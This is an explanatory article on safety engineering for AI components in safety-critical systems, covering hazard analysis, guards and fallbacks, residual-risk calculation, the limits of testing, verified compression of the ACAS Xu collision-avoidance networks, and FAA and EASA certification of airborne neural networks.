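# Safety engineering for AI components in safety-critical systems: checking outputs, covering hazards and preventing extraction

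## How safety engineering treats a component it cannot trust

Safety engineering is the discipline of building machines and plants so that they rarely hurt people or damage their surroundings. Engineers developed its methods for boilers, railways, aircraft and reactors, and now apply them to any safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can injure or kill. More and more of these systems contain an AI component, usually a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The network may steer a vehicle, read a medical scan or choose a drug dose.

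Nobody can explain in detail why a large neural network gives the outputs it does. Engineers who want to use one therefore have to work out how much of the danger they can contain from outside, without relying on an understanding of its internals.

### The conventional sequence

Safety engineers conventionally start by finding the hazards and deciding how often each can be allowed to occur. They then add safeguards until the system should meet those rates, and set out the evidence that it does. This method could be applied to an infusion pump (the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a vein) with an AI component that reads the patient's monitors and picks a new flow rate every minute.

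A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a drug pump running at ten times the right rate. To find hazards, engineers apply a list of guidewords to each function of the system. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) lists "none", "too much", "too little", "too late", "opposite" and several more. For the pump, "too much" means an overdose, "none" means the patient gets no drug, and "too late" means the rate no longer suits the patient. The guide also adds prompts for AI, such as distribution shift, where the inputs in service stop resembling the training examples. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that some AI systems will need further guidewords, such as "is a lie" or "is biased".

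Each hazard then gets a tolerable rate, which is lower for more severe harm. For airliners, the rule is that no catastrophic failure should occur in the combined operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a ceiling of roughly one failure per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Cars are far more dangerous, with a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States. A self-driving car with one death per billion miles, averaging 30 miles an hour, would have about 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want self-driving cars to be a hundred or even a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would make them about as safe as airliners or safer.

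ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, ranks safeguards in an order taken from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The first choice is to design the danger out, the second is to add guards and protective devices, and the third is to inform the user. For example, a drug pump needs no guard against a lethal dose if its reservoir is too small to hold one. If the danger can't be designed out, engineers add a guard, a separate component that checks the AI's output, or its effect, and can block or replace the output. The system also needs a fallback for when the guard rejects an output or no output arrives. The pump might return to the rate that the doctor prescribed.

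Safeguards can fail too, so engineers revisit the hazard analysis whenever they add one. They also keep the protective parts separate from everything else and as small as possible, because they can examine a small part completely.

The last step is assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated property of the system. Engineers present these in an assurance case, which breaks a top claim, such as that the pump will overdose a patient no more than once in a given number of hours, into smaller claims until each rests on a test, an analysis or a measurement. For the software, Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers must show that the specification is right for the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no harm.

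### What a learned component lacks

All this assumes a written specification of what each component should do, which a learned component doesn't have. Its training examples serve as the specification instead, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. This specification always has gaps, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs will produce suitably similar outputs.

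Inspecting a network's internals doesn't fill the gaps. In a conventional pump program, an engineer can find the line that caps the dose and test it separately, but a network has no such line. Developers can add training examples of overdoses, but they cannot tell from the network's parameters whether it has learned a cap or something that only resembles one. They also cannot treat each danger separately. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of TR 5469, warns that examples added to reduce one risk can disturb what earlier examples did for another.

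Good test results can be misleading. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used background snow as its main evidence for a bear, so it would have done well on any test in which the bears stood in snow. Researchers have begun to match groups of artificial neurons with recognisable concepts, which might one day expose such shortcuts routinely. But in the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby judged this work still some way short of the understanding that assurance requires.

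### Three kinds of failure

Viewed from outside, the pump's AI component can fail in three ways:

- An **availability failure** means that the component gives no usable output in time. The minute passes and the pump has no new flow rate.
- An **integrity failure** means that the output is wrong, whatever the cause. The patient needs 5 millilitres an hour and the component asks for 50.
- A **confidentiality failure** means that the component's parameters, training data or behaviour become known to someone who should not have them. A thief buys a used pump and copies the network from its memory.

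A guard often turns a wrong output into a missing one. When it blocks a wrong flow rate, the patient's safety depends on the pump's fallback. Blocking the output makes sense if the pump can hold the prescribed rate for an hour, but it is a poor choice for a machine that has no safe way to stop.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability form a standard triad in information security. The IET guide ranks integrity and availability as the most important for operating safety systems. A breach of confidentiality can cause physical harm only indirectly. Someone who knows a leaked network's design can work out which inputs trigger a wrong output, and then supply them.

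Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace the same chain from a security failure to damage in the world in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They also warn anyone calculating failure rates that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million times.

### Outputs that a guard can check

A guard is only as useful as the output allows. A *checkable output* is one that a conventionally engineered guard can accept or reject in time, using information that does not depend on the AI being right. Four conditions have to hold:

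1. There is a property that makes the output safe, and a conventional program can test for it.
2. The guard has trustworthy information to test it with.
3. The test finishes early enough for the system to act on the result.
4. The system has a safe fallback for when the test fails.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an unmanned aircraft that may fly anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace can meet all four conditions. The property is that the aircraft stays inside the block. An ordinary navigation system supplies the position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over and turn the aircraft back. The time available depends on geometry, because the guard has to act while the aircraft still has room to turn. The guard can ignore whatever the AI does in the middle of the block.

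The second condition fails in the most awkward way. To check whether a car's planned path is safe, a guard needs the positions of any pedestrians. This requires perception, which means turning sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects and their positions. In a self-driving car, the AI usually produces that list, so a guard that uses the same list will approve a path through a pedestrian the AI has missed.

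A guard can only partly check whether an infusion pump's flow rate is safe. It can check for an overdose by comparing each rate with a maximum that the doctor entered, but it would also accept a rate of zero, which delivers no drug.

Where the conditions do hold, checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, the task might be to find two whole numbers, both larger than one, whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries the primes in order won't find a factor until the twenty-third, 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication. The check works the same way whether the answer came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess, because it uses only the answer itself.

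A route for a warehouse vehicle is somewhat similar. Planning it may take a long search, but the guard only has to compare each position along it with a map of the shelves. The guard doesn't need proof that the route is the shortest one, and the route doesn't contain any. An answer usually has to meet fewer requirements to be safe than to be good, which also makes the guard's job smaller than the AI's.

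Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to schedules, program code and engineering designs, arguing that the origin of a result does not matter if it satisfies verification tools that engineers trust. They also note that an AI system might propose an aeroplane so lopsided that the aerodynamic simulator cannot handle it, in which case engineers can place little trust in the check. A certificate also covers only the property it is about. For example, the warehouse route may be clear of every shelf on the map and still run into one that somebody has since moved.

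### How much danger remains

Suppose the AI component gives dangerous outputs at a rate λ. The guard catches a fraction C of them, called its *detection coverage*. Each time it catches one, the fallback takes over, and the fallback fails with probability p.

Dangerous events can then happen by two routes. Outputs that the guard misses occur at a rate of λ(1 − C). Outputs that the guard catches but the fallback fails to make safe occur at a rate of λ·C·p. The remaining rate r is the sum:

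r = λ[(1 − C) + C·p]

Suppose the component gives one dangerous output per thousand hours (λ = 0.001 per hour), the checker catches 99% of these outputs (C = 0.99), and the fallback fails one time in a thousand when it is needed (p = 0.001). Missed outputs then contribute 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ dangerous events per hour, and failed fallbacks contribute 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.001, or just under 10⁻⁶. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous event in roughly 91,000 hours of operation.

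| Detection coverage C | Chance p that the fallback fails | Remaining rate r per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guard) | not applicable | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the guard misses one dangerous output in a hundred, even a perfect fallback barely reduces r, so money spent on a better one is mostly wasted. Cutting the misses to one in a thousand reduces r more than fivefold. A perfect guard, with C = 1, still leaves λ·p, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, because the fallback can fail when it is needed. To get from λ = 0.001 to the airliner's 10⁻⁹, the whole bracket must shrink to one in a million, so neither the guard's miss rate nor the fallback's failure rate can be higher than that.

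These figures are also too optimistic. C is an average over the dangerous outputs that occur in service, and an attacker who knows which ones the guard misses will provoke only those. The value of p should be the chance that the fallback fails when the guard calls on it, which may well be higher than its average chance of failure. For example, a broken sensor that gave the AI bad data can give the fallback the same bad data. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

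The formula also omits false alarms. Suppose the guard rejects a good output every ten hours, and a botched takeover is dangerous in itself. The needless takeovers then add 0.1 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁴, dangerous failures per hour, which is about nine times the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in the worked example. A guard that raises more false alarms can therefore make a system more dangerous than one that misses slightly more bad outputs.

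The formula does not account for hazards that the guard was not designed to handle. For those, engineers need a separate measure called *hazard coverage*, the share of identified hazards that have a safeguard that does not depend on the AI being right. Suppose the analysis of the pump found four hazards: too much drug, too little drug, air in the line, and no new flow rate. The doctor's ceiling guards against too much drug, a bubble detector handles air in the line, and a timer restores the prescribed rate when no output arrives. Nothing catches a flow rate that is too low, so hazard coverage is three in four. If underdoses happen once in 10,000 hours, the patient faces that risk of 10⁻⁴ per hour no matter how good the guard against overdoses is.

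Hazard coverage is a crude measure because it gives minor hazards the same weight as lethal ones and leaves out any that nobody identified. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent accidents arose from unforeseen interactions among components that all met their requirements. In such accidents, there may be no wrong output for a guard to catch.

### Why testing alone is not enough

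Engineers need much of this machinery because they cannot run the AI component for long enough to show that it fails as rarely as required. After n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information about the system, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. Bloomfield and Rushby take this rule from the literature on software reliability. One can derive it by assuming that the failure rate is constant but unknown, and that every value seemed equally plausible before the test. The chance of a further m hours without a failure is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n.

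A system must run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before engineers can expect it to have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next billion. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need about three billion hours of failure-free testing. These estimates hold only if the tests reproduce the conditions of real use in their true proportions, testers judge every result correctly, and future use resembles past use.

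Airliner certification relies on examining the design as well as testing. Engineers examine the design first and become confident that it contains few or no faults, which makes the test results stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference. If someone is already 95 per cent confident that a system is free of faults, the method lets them treat n failure-free hours as good evidence for about 10n more. A new aircraft type may fly only 10⁵ hours in its first year, so 10⁴ failure-free hours of testing are good evidence that it will get through that year without failure. Experience from the first year then helps to provide evidence for the second.

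A learned component gets no such benefit, because the prior confidence comes from understanding the design, and engineers lack that understanding of neural networks.

Testing can support modest claims. About 3,000 failure-free hours support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that λ is no higher than 0.001 per hour, and about 3,000 successful takeovers support the claim that p is no higher than 0.001 with the same confidence. With a perfect guard, those two figures multiply to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would take about three million hours to show by direct testing. Guards are attractive largely because each part has to meet a target that engineers can measure or prove. However, the multiplication holds only if the parts fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm this for diverse AI components. Ordinary AI benchmarks cannot replace such tests, because their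 questions are not a random sample of what the component will meet in service.

### Guard the component or make it trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with guards, the simplest of which can be assured by conventional methods. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to gain confidence in the component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and internal restrictions. Most real projects fall between the two, and differ in how much their assurance case relies on the AI itself behaving well.

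Part of the case for guarding an untrusted component is that engineers have done it for a long time. They used much the same methods when they first had to put off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality into critical systems. Nuclear plants have also long had layers of this kind. A control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system, which provides the safety guarantee, stops it if the others fail.

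Winther and Fredriksen (2025) add in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that a guard treats the AI as a black box, so the AI can keep learning in service without invalidating the safety argument. They prefer an arrangement in which an independent safety function already protects the plant. If the AI misbehaves, it trips that function too often, which is a reliability problem and much easier to tolerate than a safety problem.

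Without an independent safety function, safety depends more on the guard. Winther and Fredriksen then want engineers to show that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over control before the system enters an unsafe state, that the older control logic can keep the system safe from the point where it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that logic fail. This is essentially the Simplex design, and it works only if the process changes slowly enough for the handover to succeed.

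Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a monitor that screens outputs will discard any it does not recognise as acceptable, including some that are better than anything a conventional program would have produced. They prefer a monitor that checks the state of the machine and intervenes at the last possible moment, which restricts the AI less but leaves the fallback less time to act.

The better argument for working on the component itself is that some outputs can't be checked. On a busy street, a guard without AI gets only a crude picture of the scene and usually responds by braking hard. Adding AI gives the guard a more detailed picture, but the guard then needs assurance of its own. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training discounts rare events. They also conclude that developers must redesign these components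 to hold a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and permitted to work. This is still a research goal, and nobody can yet include such a component in an assurance case for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem". This seems too strong. Their arguments show that present methods do not provide the assurance that critical systems need. That is enough to justify guards today, but it is little evidence of what better methods might achieve. In their longer report, they are more moderate and accept that systems which rely on AI for perception need both approaches.

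Sometimes engineers can avoid the choice by changing the task. In an example from that longer report, an autonomous shuttle bus no longer needs sophisticated perception if it runs on its own fenced track. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a cable under the road surface could keep a car in its lane with a few lines of ordinary code. This is sensible for a factory yard, but installing cables across a national road network would be a very large construction project.

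### What the standards cover

TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI. Developers can put AI inside a safety function, so that safety depends on the AI being right. They can guard AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function. Or they can use AI as a tool to design and develop safety functions. TR 5469 also notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

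The report also gives an example of a scheme that classifies AI by technology and by use. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, and Class II covers AI for which they can fill the gaps with additional methods. Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods were known when the report came out in January 2024. If strict separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function, the existing standards apply whatever the class.

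A guarded controller does not automatically qualify for that treatment. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of indirect influence, and a controller whose bad outputs repeatedly trigger the guard seems to fit that description. The table lists no adequate methods for Class III with indirect influence either.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. The reason, according to the proposal that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment, is that gaps in the existing standards make it hard for industry to adopt AI in safety-critical systems. Part 1 of the three-part specification holds the requirements and keeps the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, according to the project entry *Artificial intelligence*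 from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples of application.

ISO and IEC approved work on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* in September 2023, and the IET guide gave 2026 as the planned year of publication. The latest recorded step is the close of voting on a committee draft on April 11, 2026. Committee drafts are open to technical changes, so the examples in Part 3 could still change after that date.

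## Aircraft networks that can be compared with a reference answer

An AI output is easiest to check when somebody has already worked out the right answer. However, the equipment on board an aircraft may have too little memory to store the answers or be too slow to compute them in time. Engineers may then train a network as a smaller or faster substitute and compare its outputs with the original answers on the ground, where they have plenty of memory and time.

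Two aviation projects use networks whose outputs can be compared with a reference answer. In one, the network replaces a huge table of collision-avoidance manoeuvres, where a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. In the other, it replaces a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude, where a wrong answer usually only wastes fuel.

### A table too large for the aircraft

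ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to the system that airliners carry today. Once a second, it gives one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can continue on its course. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" call for 3 degrees per second.

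The advisory depends on seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose safe vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory.

The designers scored each advisory in advance for every combination of inputs, or state, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the best score. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) starts from a table with 120 million states and five scores for each. At four bytes per score, the 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB, even after engineers had reduced the table by a factor of 180. Flight computers have far less memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GE Aerospace model with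 512 MB.

Julian and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the scores from the seven inputs. With ordinary training, it matched only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. They raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent by penalising errors more heavily if they might change which advisory scored best. Over all states, including the many in which the drone can carry on, the network's best advisory differed from the table's about 2 per cent of the time.

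Published figures for the size of the compressed system vary widely because they count different things:

| Reduction | Networks | What the smaller figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 GB to 2.4 MB, a factor of 1,000 | 1 | 600,000 parameters at four bytes each |
| 4 GB to 3 MB | 45 | About 600,000 parameters in total |
| 4 GB to 150 MB | 45 | More than the parameters alone |

The factor of 1,000 comes from Julian and colleagues. Researchers later divided the job among 45 smaller networks, each with six layers of 50 artificial neurons. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023) gives the 3 MB figure for these networks, which is close to the roughly 2.4 MB needed to store all 45 at 13,305 parameters each. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) gives the 150 MB figure. This is about sixty times what the parameters need as plain numbers, so it probably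 includes overhead from the way the networks are stored. None of the three figures includes any protection against the networks' mistakes.

### Proving agreement box by box

A network that disagrees with the table in 2 per cent of states needs some such protection. Damour and colleagues provide it by keeping a small part of the table on board, for the states where they cannot show that the network agrees with it. Their method has five steps:

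1. Train the network on the whole table. Developers usually worry that a network will memorise its examples, but here memorising is the aim, so the same data can serve for training and testing.
2. Divide the input space into boxes. The table has entries only at certain values of each input, and neighbouring values form the edges of a box. With three inputs, each box has eight corners, and each corner is an entry in the table.
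3. Try to prove that, anywhere in the box, the network can give only advisories that the table gives there.
4. Store every box for which the proof fails, with the table entries it needs.
5. In flight, find out whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

A box *b* passes if decisions_NN(*b*) ⊆ decisions_LUT(*b*), where NN is the network and LUT is the lookup table. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box. The box fails if the network gives "clear of conflict" at any point inside it.

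Testing cannot settle this, because a box contains infinitely many points. Damour and colleagues use formal verification, in which a computer program proves a mathematical statement about how another program behaves. The first of their two stages uses a fast tool called DeepPoly, which takes the whole box as input and calculates, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network could produce. If those ranges rule out every forbidden advisory, the box passes.

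The ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, a value minus itself is always zero, but if we know only that each term lies between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. DeepPoly tracks more than each term's range, but it still loses information. When it can't prove that a box passes, the result is "unknown", and the network may or may not be faulty.

Damour and colleagues pass the unknown boxes to two slower but exact tools, Reluplex and Planet. Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive value or outputs zero. Once a tool has fixed which of the two each neuron does, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Although the tools can rule out most of them in large groups, the computation still grows very quickly with network size.

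To keep the task manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second (roughly 300 and 280 miles per hour) and set τ to zero. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes for each network they tried, and the exact tools took another 48 to 63 hours. These checks run on the ground, so the aircraft only has to look up whether its current state lies in a stored box.

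Damour and colleagues report that storing the failed boxes takes 974 kB for a network from earlier work and about 4 kB for each of two new networks. The corners of each box take up 24 bytes, so the earlier network has about 40,000 failures and each new one has about 170.

The 4 kB figure may be too low. Christensen and colleagues give 162 kB and 39 kB for the same paper's two best designs. Pagetti also reports later attempts on 304,000 boxes with other networks. The most successful left about 18,000 boxes unproved, which would need around 430 kB. But even 974 kB is far smaller than a 4 GB table, so the disagreement does not affect the case for the method on this restricted problem.

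### How much of the problem the proof covers

Even within the 304,000 boxes, the network can differ from the table. In about 13 per cent of them, the table gives more than one advisory, and the network may give any of these at any point in the box. If the table gives "strong left" at one corner and "clear of conflict" at the rest, the network could give "clear of conflict" right next to the "strong left" corner. The boxes are small, so this leaves modest room for disagreement.

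The fixed speeds are a larger gap. Damour and colleagues chose fast aircraft because they consider this the worst case most of the time and say that slower aircraft usually get similar advisories. This engineering judgement is reasonable, but the proof does not cover it.

Pagetti's later results remove this restriction. Letting both speeds vary raises the number of boxes from 304,000 to about 36.8 million, and the earlier network would have taken more than a year to verify. A network trained to resist small changes in its inputs took 29 days, and the tools proved 93.4 per cent of its boxes. Another, whose training limits how steeply its outputs can change, took 3 days, and the tools proved 92.9 per cent of its boxes. Developers can therefore make verification much faster by considering it when they choose a network.

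The remaining 7 per cent or so amounts to about 2.5 million boxes. With five inputs, the corners of each box take 40 bytes, so storing them all would take about 100 MB, not counting the table entries. This would still fit in 512 MB, but the exceptions would take up far more memory than the networks, and most of the thousandfold saving would be lost. These runs also leave out τ.

Christensen and colleagues' open-source rebuild of the design covers more values of τ and adds vertical manoeuvres. It uses two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They run each network at every point in the table's grid, rather than proving anything about boxes, and store every point where it gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so engineers can check them all, and the network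 and stored points together always give the table's advisory for the rounded state.

The HCAS networks are right at 99.65 per cent of points and, with their exceptions, take up 4.76 MiB. The VCAS networks are right at 97.77 per cent and take up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for exceptions. A less accurate network would need more storage for exceptions, but the advisories would be just as correct. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on how well the training went, which is an unusual strength for a system with an AI component.

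However, the rounding can make HCAS differ from the original system when a state falls between grid points, because the original interpolates between them. At long range, the grid points in HCAS are 5,000 feet or more apart, and bearings go up in steps of 9 degrees. HCAS also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard allows speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the problem, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and warn that the finished system would be considerably larger.

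The comparison with the 4 GiB needed for the full table makes the saving look larger than it is. The 40 parts of HCAS contain about 2.15 million grid points in total, so a plain list with one byte per point for the advisory would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the hybrid. For VCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB. The hybrid takes 222.83 MiB as built, but would take about 20 MiB if its exceptions were packed more tightly. The networks may still be worth using on the full problem, but these two examples don't show that they are.

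### Agreement on advisories and safety

Storing only the advisory for each of the 120 million states that Julian and colleagues used would take about 120 MB. The full table is much larger because it holds five scores for every state. ACAS Xu needs those scores because its sensors are imperfect. It estimates several states the aircraft might be in, weights each one, adds up the weighted scores for each advisory, and picks the best advisory.

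This creates a gap in the proofs of Damour and colleagues and the checks of Christensen and colleagues, which cover only the advisory that wins in each state. Suppose that two states, A and B, are equally likely and that a higher score is better:

| State | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

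Left is best in A and right is best in B according to both the network and the table. But a right turn has the better total with the table's scores, and a left turn has the better total with the network's. In the experiment by Julian and colleagues, the network ranked the five advisories differently from the table in 38 per cent of states, although the best one differed in only 2 per cent. Their simulations included sensor noise and the network still did well on average, so reversals like this may be rare. To rule them out, engineers would have to prove limits on the errors in the scores themselves.

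Julian and colleagues also compared the safety of the table and the network by simulating more than 1.5 million encounters, most of them chosen because the aircraft would pass close to each other. The chance of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, about 18 per cent lower. The network also gave fewer alerts. In one encounter, it advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the drone passed safely in front of the intruder. The table's later advice led to a near collision. Julian and colleagues suggest that the network does better because its advice changes smoothly between grid points, whereas the table's advice jumps from one point to the next.

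So a network can disagree with the table and be safer on average, and forcing it back to the table's answer may remove some of the improvement. But the disagreements can still be dangerous, because a good average can hide a small region where the network would steer the drone into an intruder. The boxes catch such a failure as long as the table is correct in that region.

Damour and colleagues treat the table as the specification because the aviation authorities have recognised it as a standard. Earlier researchers used Reluplex to prove ten avoidance properties directly, but Damour and colleagues object that these properties had no explicit link to the standard and were too few for certification. They also compare the hybrid with the original table in simulated encounters, as extra evidence that matching the table gives the right behaviour in flight.

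Sensors remain a common cause of failure for the network, the check for stored boxes and the table. If the measured distance to the intruder is wrong, all three use the same wrong number. In the remaining-rate formula, detection coverage may be close to 1 for disagreements with the table, but it is zero for a bad measurement that all three accept.

Engineers must also ensure that the aircraft runs the same network they checked, and runs it fast enough. Pagetti's group built a tool that turns a trained network into simple program code whose outputs match the original to within about one part in a million. An analysis of this code for one ACAS Xu network gave an upper limit of about 6.1 million processor cycles per advisory. On a slow chip running 60 million cycles a second, this takes about a tenth of a second, well within the one-second limit.

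### A network that only recommends an altitude

Recommended Cruise Level, a system from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, suggests the best altitude to a pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved a way for Collins to show that the network meets FAA rules. Cofer works for Collins.

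The company chose the function because its failure could do little harm. Aviation software is sorted into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Recommended Cruise Level is at level D, for minor effects. If the network suggests a poor altitude, the pilot can ignore it, and in controlled airspace the aircraft can't climb until air traffic control agrees.

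This greatly reduced what Collins had to prove. An occasional wrong altitude is tolerable, so Collins could rely mainly on tests showing that the network was accurate enough across its operating domain. For ACAS Xu, Damour and colleagues looked for proofs that covered every point in the input space, because a wrong advisory in even one small region could be catastrophic. Collins also described the network's design, intended use, training data and training process. The FAA did not lower its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

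Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year on a function that offered pilots nothing new, according to Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). The company wanted to find out whether a network could be certified at all.

The low level applies only to this use of the network. If Collins connected the same network directly to the autopilot, a pilot would no longer review each suggestion before the aircraft climbed, and the company would have to assess the hazards again. The argument also assumes that pilots consider each suggestion, since a pilot who accepts them all without thinking adds no protection.

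### Two regulators, two routes

The usual checks for flight software don't work well on neural networks. Testers normally record which parts of a program their tests have run, because an untested part may do something nobody intended. In a network, almost every neuron takes part in every calculation, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Engineers are also expected to trace the parts of ordinary software back to particular requirements, but according to Cofer (2023) they can't do this for a network's layers or parameters.

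The FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant separately, starting with low-risk functions, and plans to write more general guidance from what it learns. It also wants measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Engineers can supply these easily if there is a reference answer, because they can measure the error at as many points as they like.

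The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance and puts more weight on how developers collect data and train and test the network. Its initial policy excludes AI components from levels A and B, the two most critical, and accepts only networks that finish learning before they enter service. A developer can't avoid this exclusion by presenting the AI as a small part of a larger system.

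Case-by-case approval gets real applications through sooner, but the next company can't be sure the same evidence will be enough. General guidance is more predictable, but EASA has to write it before gaining much experience. The two regulators differ less in practice, since the FAA also began at level D.

Christensen and colleagues argue that their ACAS Xu hybrid automatically meets several of EASA's objectives, including one that requires numerical limits on a network's error on inputs outside its training data. Every grid point is in the training data, so there are no such inputs. But a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, which would presumably put the network at one of the two levels EASA excludes. EASA would then refuse a network that engineers had compared with the right answer at every grid point, while accepting a less critical one tested only on a sample. This is odd but defensible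 as a first step, because few critical functions come with a complete table of answers. An exception for those that do would be reasonable once somebody has built such a system at full scale.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests a similar allowance for software tools. It says that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool, that is, formally show that it is fit for use, if they fully and independently verify its outputs.

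### Where the rules stood in 2026

EASA's rules for AI were still proposals in 2026. In November 2025, it published the first proposal, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's paper for the September conference lists the first proposal among its recent work but doesn't mention a second.

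In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its technical guidance, which is open for comment until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap.

Europe and the United States are also working on a joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the planned date for the first version, but Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the working group couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. According to The Air Current, it will also be limited to networks that learned from examples with known answers and are frozen, meaning they no longer change after training. The FAA has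 reservations about the draft because it deals more with how developers build a network than with how the finished network performs.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a likely early candidate was a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approvals and describes the industry as exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

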